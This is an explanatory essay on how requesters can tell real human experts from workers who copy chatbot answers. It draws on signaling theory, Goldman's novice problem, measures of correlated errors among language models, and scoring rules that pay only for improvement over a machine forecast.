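# Eliciting human expertise when plausible machine-written answers cost almost nothing

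## Why a well-written answer no longer shows who knows

Eliciting expertise means getting people who know a subject to say what they know, and telling them apart from people who don't. Companies that train AI systems have to do this when they buy judgments from doctors, lawyers or programmers, and so do journal editors, courts and newspapers. The buyer usually knows less about the subject than the people it pays. It used to be able to judge them by their answers, because someone who wrote clearly and to the point about a hard question had probably studied it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write that way about nearly any question for anyone who asks.

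Suppose a company is collecting training data for a medical model and asks whether a certain drug needs a lower dose in a patient with failing kidneys. The company is the requester, the party that pays for judgments and must decide whom to trust. It receives ten answers, all fluent and all covering the considerations a textbook would list. Four are from pharmacists and kidney specialists who worked through the case, and six are from copyists, workers who pasted the question into a chatbot and submitted its answer as their own. The requester cannot tell from reading the answers which ones came from the experts.

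Journalists already work under these conditions. Qwoted, an American platform where reporters post questions and experts reply, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). Some do not seem to exist. Others are real people commenting far outside their field, or business owners who hand their account to an assistant, who uses ChatGPT to answer whatever reporters ask. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) had earlier listed more than 50 apparently invented experts with over 1,000 appearances in the British press. Pressflow, a service similar to Qwoted, turned away 25 of 37 applicants in one surge. These counts rest partly on detection software and unanswered emails, so some individual cases may be wrong.

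### Who is able, and who did the work

The requester in the kidney case doesn't know who is able to answer or who did the work. Economists call the first problem hidden type and the second hidden effort. A person can easily have the ability without making the effort, or the reverse. A kidney specialist with a full inbox may paste the question into a chatbot, and a conscientious layman may read for two hours and still get the dose wrong.

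*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives examples of poor answers that come from a lack of knowledge and from a lack of effort. Most people asked which American state is closest to Africa guess Florida because they don't know that it is Maine. Students who grade each other's essays may look at the name on top and check the grammar to save themselves the effort of reading. The people who guess Florida agree with one another, and so do the graders who check only grammar. Information that takes little effort to get, and that people can agree on without doing the task, is called a cheap signal, and a chatbot's answer is a very good one.

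The two problems also need different remedies. An entrance exam can keep out the layman, but it doesn't stop a busy specialist from submitting a machine's answer. Supervision keeps the specialist honest, but the layman's answers are still wrong. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model both problems with one equation. A worker's submission is the sum of one part that depends on ability and effort and another bought from a machine, and the employer sees only the sum.

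### Why a signal has to cost something

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard economic account of how a degree or a piece of writing comes to carry information about its owner. In its model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is and has to rely on signals, which are visible features that applicants can change by spending time, effort or money. A signal distinguishes able applicants from less able ones only if the able can acquire it with less time, effort or money.

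In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set bar and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the bar raises a worker's wage by 1. If the bar is above 1, the less productive workers stay below it because reaching it would cost them more than they would gain. If it is also below 2, the more productive workers reach it because it costs them less than 1. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore sorts everyone correctly, even though education in the example adds nothing to what people produce. The workers' choices confirm the employer's belief that those who reach the bar are more productive. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing their behaviour alone.

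Now suppose a machine supplies the signal to both groups at the same price per unit. To separate the groups, a bar must cost the less productive more than 1 to reach and the more productive less than 1. No bar can do both when the price is the same, so either everyone clears it or nobody does. The employer learns nothing about who is more productive and pays everyone the average. Economists call this pooling, and it happens whenever both groups face the same price, even if that price is above zero.

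Real costs are rarely quite equal, because a pharmacist can still correct a machine draft faster than a layman can. If the costs in Spence's example are 0.10 and 0.09 per unit, a bar between 10 and about 11 still separates the able from the less able. But the able now spend at least 0.9 to gain 1, whereas the lowest bar in the original example cost them about 0.5. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses the general case. Assistance saves the less able more effort, so the gap in costs narrows and the able must produce more to stand out. Depending on the prices and the technology, the outcome can be full sorting at a higher cost or pooling. Vaccari contrasts the written product with a "hard signal" such as a supervised work trial, in which the able keep a larger advantage. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, as the price of machine output approaches zero, effort disappears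 and nobody gains from standing out any more.

Employers seem to have noticed that a well-written application is now weaker evidence of ability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that employers on the labour platform Freelancer.com paid a premium for closely tailored applications before language models spread, and a much smaller one afterwards. They estimate that without such signals the most able fifth of workers would win 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth 14% more. General readers have adjusted less. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) finds that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. Readers in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) preferred machine answers to questions from Quora and Stack Overflow as long as they did not know the source. In *People over trust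 AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay readers judged inaccurate machine answers to be as valid as doctors' answers. Models have become more accurate since then, which improves the answers people copy but does not make those answers better evidence of what the people copying them know.

Professional readers are not much better at spotting machine-written answers. In an experiment at a British university by Scarfe and colleagues, cited by Cetemen and Ozdenoren, examiners missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers, which also scored higher than those of real students.

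### Goldman's novice

A requester who cannot judge the answers can try to judge the people who give them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, and has no opinion of his own that he trusts, can have good reason to believe one over the other. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field, can answer new questions in it, if need be with outside apparatus or data banks, and knows more than the vast majority of people. A person who simply queries a model might seem to meet the first two requirements, but does not meet the third, because anyone can get the same answer.

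Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people in the field, the experts' interests, and their track records. Easily generated text weakens arguments and agreement the most as evidence.

An argument can persuade a novice in two ways. If he can check its premises and see that they support the conclusion, it hardly matters who wrote it. Usually he cannot, because the premises belong to the specialty, but he can still judge how well each expert argues. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other has none, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. Goldman was already wary of quickness and smoothness as evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. Now that a chatbot can produce a rebuttal to any objection within seconds at almost no cost, a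 good performance may also be explained by the use of one. The impression of mastery therefore loses most of its value as evidence, though the steps a requester can check himself remain as useful as before.

With agreement, Goldman's worry is the guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let A and B be two people who assert it. The novice should multiply his odds on H by

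When A and B both assert H, the strength of their combined evidence for H is [P(A asserts H | H true) / P(A asserts H | H false)] × [P(B asserts H | A does, H true) / P(B asserts H | A does, H false)]. B's assertion adds support for H only if B is more likely to agree with A when H is true than when H is false.

If B is just as likely to follow A when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and B's agreement adds nothing, even if B doesn't always follow A. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

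In the kidney case, suppose the model is right on 75% of such yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. One "yes" from it multiplies the odds on yes by 3. If all six copyists used that model, their six answers still multiply the odds by only 3. A requester who took them for six independent people would multiply the odds by 3 six times, a factor of 729. Two specialists who work separately, are each right 80% of the time, and both answer "yes" multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16.

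People who copy from the same source can be harder to recognise than a guru's followers, because they may be strangers on different continents. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume experts to be independent until there is reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this because people in one field so often take their views from a common third party. His caution seems even more justified now that the third party can be a program anyone can consult.

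Credentials remain more reliable evidence of ability. A licence earned in a supervised exam still shows ability, though one based on essays or remote tests shows less. Cetemen and Ozdenoren note that the accountancy body ACCA moved its session exams to test centres from March 2026 wherever it could, citing concerns about the security of remote exams. But no credential can show that its holder did the work this time. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that knowing a respected colleague chose the words in an email is a reason to take those words seriously, and that this reason weakens if the colleague merely assented to what a model wrote.

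Knowing people's interests still helps in choosing whom to believe when those interests differ. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company sponsors. But nearly all paid answerers have the same interest, which is to collect the fee with little effort. Knowing this does not help the requester choose among the ten, although it is a reason to consider changing what the fee rewards.

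Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Only a specialist can say today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there can check on the day. When a question has thousands of possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain why someone is repeatedly right in advance. They may have a way of knowing that others lack, but they may also have copied a model's answers. Copying gives them the same track record as the model, which the novice could have matched by copying too. A track record therefore still shows whose answers are correct, but it shows expertise only if it is better than the model's.

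*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues for abandoning the problem because judging the people who testify will not reliably lead a novice to a better justified view. A requester is better placed than Goldman's novice, though, because it can set the questions, ask them many times and decide what to pay for.

### Three quantities and one table

Distinguishing three kinds of answer helps show what a payment could reward. The notation comes from the model in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The ground truth, Y, is the correct answer, which may become known later, at a cost, or never. A worker's own signal, X, is what the worker concludes from their own knowledge and effort. The machine answer, Z, is a model's reply, which both requester and worker can get at almost no cost. The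 requester sees only what the worker submits, which may be X, Z or a mixture of the two.

Suppose a machine answers yes to each of 100 yes-or-no questions and is correct on 75 of them. Two specialists separately answer the same questions, and each is right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no.

| Own signals of the two specialists | Truth is yes | Truth is no | All questions |
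|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 48 | 1 | 49 |
| One yes, one no | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Both no | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The specialists agree on 68 questions. Each says yes 65 times, and two people who said yes that often without looking at the questions would agree on 54.5 of them on average. Correlation here means the agreement above that average, which is 13.5 questions for the specialists. The machine answer cannot have produced this surplus because it is the same on all 100 questions. The specialists must be picking up information about the individual questions that the machine answer does not contain. Two copyists agree on all 100 questions, but so would two people who always said yes without looking at them, so the copyists' surplus is zero.

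If the requester ignores Z, plain correlation can make the copyists look far better than the specialists. This happens when a mirror-image set of 100 questions, on which the machine answer is no, is added to the first. Chance agreement over all 200 questions is 100 for either pair, but the specialists agree on 136 and the copyists on 200. Kong and Schoenebeck define a measure that captures the effect of taking Z into account. It is the sum, over every pair of possible answers, of the gap between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur by chance. Across all the questions, the measure is 0.36 for the specialists and 1 for the copyists. Computed separately for each machine answer and then averaged, it is 0.27 for the specialists and 0 for the copyists.

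With the same numbers, if everyone else copies, a specialist who reports honestly on the first 100 questions matches the others 65 times, while one who copies matches them every time. If the requester pays for agreement with other workers, no one gains by being the only honest worker, so universal copying is an equilibrium. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, an expert who knows the answer is Maine has the same reason to write Florida.

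The table depends on an assumption from Zhang and colleagues' model that, given the correct answer, a specialist's errors are independent of the machine's. This makes specialists look somewhat better than they are, because a doctor who learned from the same mistaken textbook as the machine will repeat its mistake.

How much more useful a specialist is than a copyist depends on what the requester wants. If it wants correct answers, the copyist supplies 75 in 100 and the specialist 80, a difference that takes many questions to detect. If it wants information the machine lacks, the specialist is much more useful than those five extra answers suggest, because when both specialists contradict the machine, they are right 16 times out of 19. The requester may also want human origin, or provenance, meaning that the judgment came from the person who submitted it. Provenance can matter even when the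 words are identical. A specialist's independent "yes" raises the chance that the machine's "yes" is correct from 75% to 92% (60 of the 65 questions on which a specialist says yes), while a copyist's "yes" leaves it at 75%.

A requester cannot work out any of these figures from ten submitted answers alone and needs an outside check. Sometimes the truth comes out later, when a trial's results are published or a patient recovers, and the requester can hold back part of the payment until then. If it never does, the requester can put the same question to other people and compare their answers. The requester can also mix in questions it has already answered, though someone who copies machine answers will pass those whenever the machine is right. Watching the work as it happens and asking the worker to explain it gives the most direct evidence of who did it.

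## Deciding what the human must add to the machine's answer

Which of these checks a requester needs, and whether copying is cheating, depend on what it is buying. If it only wants correct answers from any source, copying a good model does no harm. If it wants to know what a person prefers, values or has lived through, a copied answer doesn't provide that. If it wants a check on a machine, the checker helps only if they don't share the machine's errors. An answer copied from a model isn't an independent check, but it looks like a confirmation.

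Researchers who collect data from online workers make similar distinctions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them, mostly in language processing. Of the 120 who said when workers may use a model, 14 said never, 61 accepted some uses, such as polishing language or answering factual questions, and 40 accepted unrestricted use in studies of how people use models. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend restricting models when a study measures attitudes, behaviour or personal experience, and allowing controlled use when workers only have to find facts.

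### Correct answers from any source

Suppose a hospital wants a table of standard drug doses. If a pharmacist and a chatbot give the same correct dose, the table is equally good either way. The hospital loses only the pharmacist's fee, since it could have asked the chatbot itself for almost nothing. A rule against using models would serve no purpose here. The hospital should pay pharmacists extra for being right more often than the model.

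Copying lowers quality when the worker would have done better than the model, but a worker can have good reason to copy even then. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, hand it to a machine, or hand it over and check the result. In one illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the machine 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Doing the task therefore brings the worker 4.5 on average, before subtracting the effort, while handing it over unchecked brings 3.1 for no effort. A worker who is poor at checking hands the task over once the effort of doing it exceeds 1.4. The employer has more at stake, and gets at least 6.0 from the worker's own attempt but only 4.9 from the machine's.

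A worker's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, from doing everything by hand just below it to doing nothing just above it. Doubling what the worker gains from success and loses from failure would raise the threshold to 2.8. Paying more for correctness is therefore a more direct way for a requester to get correct answers than policing where the answers came from.

### Preferences, values and experience

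When a company asks patients which of two explanations is more reassuring, each patient's own reaction determines the correct answer. A model may predict those reactions well, but the company needs answers from patients to check the predictions. If the patients copied the model's answers, its predictions would seem correct even if they were wrong.

Copying may also hide how much people differ. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues argued that language models give such similar answers to open-ended questions that they form an "artificial hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that claim partly overstated. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. But the other replies contained many rarer ideas, and time was one of the least varied of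 the twelve topics they tried.

The original study counted two answers as alike when their computed similarity score passed 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also pass that threshold because they respond to the same prompt. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so they do not show how much variety a requester loses when its workers copy machine-written answers.

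A patient can let a model correct the grammar of an answer and still report their own preference. Respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey accepted editing more often than any other use of AI except studies of AI use itself. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's meaning, so it is safer to collect the patient's unedited answer too.

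### What a less accurate checker is worth

Someone who checks a machine's answers can be worth paying even if the machine is right more often than they are. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) distinguishes replacement advantage (whether one source is more accurate than another) from combination value (how much better one can do with both sources than with one alone). A requester looking for a checker needs to know the combination value.

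Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, give a general way to measure it. Let R be the average payoff from the best decisions one could make with given information. With Z for the machine answer and X for the person's own signal, the person adds

R(Z, X) − R(Z).

A copyist submits Z a second time and so adds exactly zero, however accurate Z is.

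Suppose a machine correctly answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about doses and a pharmacist correctly answers 80. Suppose also that the pharmacist is equally likely to be right whether the machine is right or wrong.

| | Pharmacist right | Pharmacist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The requester loses $100 for each wrong answer it accepts and can pay a senior panel $20 to settle any question. With the machine alone, it does best to accept every answer, which costs $1,000 for the 10 errors, because sending every question to the panel would cost $2,000. If the pharmacist also answers, the requester can accept the 74 answers on which she and the machine agree and send the 26 disagreements to the panel. This costs $200 for the two errors they share and $520 for the panel, or $720 in all. The pharmacist's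 answers therefore save $280, or $2.80 per question, even though she makes twice as many errors as the machine.

She is worth this much only because her errors differ from the machine's. If she had missed the same 10 questions as the machine and 10 others, she would be wrong in every disagreement and add nothing. The requester also needs a way to resolve disagreements. Without the panel, it would always side with the machine, which is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements.

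Two sources can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only when they are fairly sure a patient has it. The doctor's observations and the machine's analysis may together justify treatment even though neither would alone.

If the requester wants a probability instead of a decision, Tiwari and colleagues' formula gives the gain directly. Let g be the better forecast, f the weaker one, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The requester moves g part of the way towards f. If it moves by the best fixed fraction, the mean squared error falls by

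(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²],

where E stands for the average over all questions. The gain is zero only if the disagreements have no relation to the better forecaster's errors. In the pharmacist's case, with yes as 1 and no as 0, the average in the numerator is −0.08, from the 8 questions on which she alone is right. The denominator is 0.26, from the 26 disagreements. The best fraction is 0.08/0.26, or about 31% of the way towards her answer, and the mean squared error falls from 0.100 to 0.075.

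Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions about events whose outcomes were known. They combined forecasts from four language models with existing, more accurate forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the models' forecasts lowered the existing forecasts' error by 3.35%. The models helped less where many people had already traded or forecast, possibly because a large crowd had already used most of the information in the models' forecasts.

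### Measuring it on real work

A requester that knows the truth for a sample of past questions can test whether its experts add anything, without first deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, did this with 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals use a standard score, computed from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, to predict who will need urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within each pair. If the doctors used no other relevant information, a swap should help as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have made the decisions worse and only 2 better.

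The doctors evidently knew something that the score did not include, such as whether a patient was taking blood thinners. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this, because the doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, against 79% for the score at its most accurate cut-off. Much of that gap arose because the doctors were more cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, whereas following the score at that cut-off would have meant admitting only 73%. To run the same test against a chatbot, a requester would pair questions on which the chatbot gave the same answer.

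A requester can avoid losing some of the machine's information by collecting the person's answer alone and combining it with the machine's afterwards. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people recruited online judged whether videos were fake. The predictions of a detection program carried about 65% of the useful information available, and the judgments of unaided people about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the program's prediction carried only 30%, less than half as much as the program's predictions alone. One possible cause, modelled by Amin and colleagues, is that people treat the machine's advice as separate evidence when it rests partly on facts they have already considered, and so count those facts twice.

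Showing people the machine's answer first may also stop them from finding out anything new. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a rational person receives advice and then decides how much effort to put into research. The advice can make the person confident enough to skip research that would have improved the decision. On average, this can make decisions worse only if there are at least three possible states of the world, for example a mild illness, a severe one and one in which treatment is harmful. Even when decisions get no worse, a requester that already has the machine's answer is paying for the research, and gets nothing for its money if the person stops at the advice. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar loss with models acting as the second forecaster. Showing them the existing forecast cut their combination value by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

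### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking another model costs far less than asking a pharmacist. If different models made different mistakes, a requester could buy checks from several AI companies instead of asking people.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models seem to follow the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right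 on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Because of this overlap, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

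By the same formula, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 judges. This comparison favours people, because the majority view of the same pool of annotators defined the correct answer. The models were worth only 2.0 judges on another test with fixed correct answers, so their result doesn't depend on how the correct answer was defined.

Results for other panels are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models with downloadable weights were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6. Errors in that study had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between families, so using different developers made errors somewhat more independent. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's mostly failed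 to do.

Forecasts show the same pattern, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people. The human figures come from earlier research, and part of any such correlation comes from surprising events, which sensible forecasters all get wrong.

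Shared errors are especially harmful when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong. A person who copied the judge's verdict would repeat both errors.

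### When human origin buys worse labels

If models outperform the experts a requester can hire, insisting on human answers may mean paying more for worse labels. This could already happen in practice. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a clinical program called Doctorina with eight doctors on primary care cases. The program's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis more often than any doctor's did, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Each comparison used about 30 cases, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

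In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and models rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while the projects were still raising money. The people were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, where 1 would be a perfect forecast, while the human correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. No combination of people and models beat the best model alone. The sample of 30 projects is too small to rule out that a better-tuned combination would have found some useful information in the human rankings, but a requester would have had little reason to pay for the human rankings.

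Experts add more on other tasks. In Guo and colleagues' analysis of chest X-rays, radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of each of five image models, and each model added information to the reports. In forecasting, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which expert forecasters beat the leading models. By June 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) described the best AI systems as approaching skilled human forecasters. The X-ray models and the emergency score are also much simpler than current frontier models, so a requester can't assume that its own experts would add as much to a frontier model's answers. It has to measure how much they add on its own questions, and do so again when the model changes.

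A requester who wants correct answers should use whichever source is most accurate for the price, human or not. A worker who quietly submits a better model's answer has improved the data. But if the requester wants to learn about people's preferences or experience, the answers need to come from people, because even a more accurate model is only predicting what they would say.

With checks, the answer depends on the errors and what they cost. Suppose the machine in the pharmacist's example improves from 90% to 95% while she stays at 80%. She catches 4 of its 5 errors, which saves $400, but the panel charges $460 to settle the 23 questions on which they disagree, so she is no longer worth paying. If each error cost $200 instead of $100, she would be worth paying again, saving the requester $340 per 100 questions. Similarly, in a model by Amin and colleagues, the machine eventually improves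 enough to do better alone than with a person who keeps combining the evidence badly.

A checker also doesn't have to be human to make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that the forecasts of Grok 4 and of one specially trained model were unlike those of the other leading models. A group of forecasters gains most from members whose errors differ.

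## Paying by scoring rule when the truth will come out

If the answer to a question will become known, the requester can wait and pay according to how accurate the forecast was. Suppose an investor asks a specialist for the probability that a new drug will pass its final trial, with results due in six months. A flat fee gives the specialist no reason to study the earlier trials, or even to report what she thinks. The investor needs a formula that pays the most for an honest forecast and much less for one copied from a chatbot.

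### Why honest reporting earns the most

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Let p be the probability the specialist reports that the drug will pass, and let y be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The rule is proper if a specialist who believes the probability is q maximizes her expected payment by reporting p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected payment.

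Some natural formulas fail this test. Suppose the investor pays 1 − |y − p|, so that pay falls in proportion to the error. A specialist who believes the probability is 0.70 expects to earn 0.58 if she reports 0.70 and 0.70 if she reports 1, so she will claim to be certain.

The quadratic rule squares the error instead:

S = 1 − (y − p)².

Someone who believes q and reports p then expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

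Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q, so a dishonest report costs her the square of its distance from her belief. Forecasters often quote the squared error (y − p)² by itself and call it the Brier score, where lower is better.

The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the drug passes and ln(1 − p) if it fails. The specialist expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so her expected pay peaks at p = q. The payment has no lower limit, and a forecaster who reports 0 for something that then happens owes an infinite amount, so the quadratic rule is easier to use with real money.

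John McCarthy described the geometry shared by all proper scoring rules in 1956. If you plot what an honest forecaster expects to earn against what she believes, the curve is convex. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line showing what she would expect to earn from that report at each belief. The line touches the curve where her belief matches the report and lies on or below it everywhere else, so she can't expect to earn more by reporting something other than her belief.

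This assumes she cares only about her average pay and has no stake in the trial. A forecaster who dislikes risk will move her report towards 0.5 under the quadratic rule. To correct for this, Hossain and Okui let the score set her chance of winning a fixed prize.

### What a copyist earns

A proper scoring rule rewards an accurate belief, whatever its source. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Braverman and Oshri (2018) object that most work on scoring rules assumes the expert already has a belief to report. A laboratory with an expensive medical test has no opinion about a patient until it runs the test, and it will run the test only if the better forecast earns more than the test costs.

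Suppose a chatbot puts the drug's chances at 0.70. The specialist can spend a day on the earlier trials, after which she believes either 0.90 or 0.50, equally often. All these forecasts are calibrated, so events forecast at 0.90, for example, happen 90% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, a copyist who submits 0.70 has an expected payment of 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79. The specialist's expected payment is 0.91 if she arrives at 0.90 and 0.75 if she arrives at 0.50, for an average of 0.83. The copyist therefore earns about 95% as much as the specialist without doing any work.

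The investor can instead pay only for improvement on the machine. With m for the machine's forecast, the baseline, the payment becomes

(y − m)² − (y − p)².

| Specialist's forecast | Outcome | How often | Plain quadratic score | Score above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Passes | 45% | 0.99 | +0.08 |
| 0.90 | Fails | 5% | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| 0.50 | Passes | 25% | 0.75 | −0.16 |
| 0.50 | Fails | 25% | 0.75 | +0.24 |
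| Average | | | 0.83 | +0.04 |

The copyist now always gets 0, and the specialist expects 0.04. The rule is still proper because the investor fixes m before the specialist reports. Her report can't change (y − m)², so the report that maximises her expected payment is the same as before.

Research raises the specialist's expected score by 0.04 under either rule, so subtracting the baseline leaves her incentive to do it unchanged. But the investor then pays only for what the research adds. At $300 a point, the plain rule pays a copyist $237 and the specialist $249 on average. With the baseline subtracted, the copyist gets nothing and the specialist averages $12, which covers the $10 her research costs.

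Her average gain equals the average of (p − m)², the squared distance between her forecast and the machine's. Research that moves her forecast half as far from the machine's therefore earns a quarter as much. Her gain is also hard to detect in a short record, because the score above the baseline has a standard deviation of about 0.165 per question, four times its mean. About 68 questions must resolve before her average is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

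### Making research worth its cost

For a fixed budget per forecast, some proper scoring rules reward research much better than others. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the rule with payments between 0 and 1 that maximizes the gain from research. For a single probability, the best rule makes expected pay a V-shaped function of the forecaster's belief, with the point of the V at the probability everyone assigns before doing any research. When everyone can use a chatbot, that probability is the chatbot's forecast.

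In the drug example, this rule amounts to a bet on whether 0.70 is too low or too high. A report above 0.70 pays 0.71 if the drug passes and nothing if it fails. A report below 0.70 pays 0.29 if the drug passes and 1 if it fails. A report of exactly 0.70 pays 0.50. The copyist expects 0.50 from any of these reports, while the specialist expects 0.64. Her research now earns her 0.14 instead of 0.04 from the same range of payments. If the investor subtracts 0.50 from every payment, the copyist again expects nothing, and 17 questions are enough to put the specialist's average two standard errors above zero.

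However, she earns the same for reporting 0.75 as for reporting 0.95, so the rule doesn't stop her from exaggerating once she has picked a side. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule solves this with almost no loss.

The quadratic rule does worse because it isn't adjusted for the forecaster's starting point. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule would reward research with a gain of c, the quadratic rule may give as little as c². They also show that no other rule designed without knowledge of the starting point can guarantee much more. But a requester with a machine forecast knows the starting point. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) study a requester that knows little about what research could reveal and wants to maximize the worst-case gain. They find that the quadratic rule is optimal in a setting that resembles estimates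 from large samples, and the logarithmic rule is optimal when the expert keeps refining an estimate from a series of yes-or-no observations.

More money has to be at risk when the machine is more confident. For a question at even odds, *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives the smallest workable range of payments as 2c divided by the chance that research costing c reveals the answer. If $10 of research settles the question half the time, the range is $40. Li and colleagues' result extends this to other starting probabilities, raising the range to about $67 if the machine starts at 0.70 and to $400 if it starts at 0.95.

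When a task has several parts, such as ten possible faults in a trial's design, letting the expert choose the one part on which the requester scores her can reward research more than averaging her scores on every part. Suppose every part starts at even odds and a day's research has a one in ten chance of settling each of them. With a V-shaped score, that research raises her expected average by only 0.05. If she may choose the part, it raises her expected score by 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that she has settled at least one. Li and colleagues show that the advantage of letting her choose grows without limit as the number of parts increases.

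### Choosing among experts, or using several

Earlier rules by Clemen required the requester to know what research costs each expert, which it usually doesn't. Braverman and Oshri avoid this requirement with an auction. The requester works out how much each possible forecast would be worth to it, counting the machine's forecast as zero, and offers a proper rule whose expected payment equals that value. The expert who wins the contract then has an incentive to choose the research that creates the most value after its cost.

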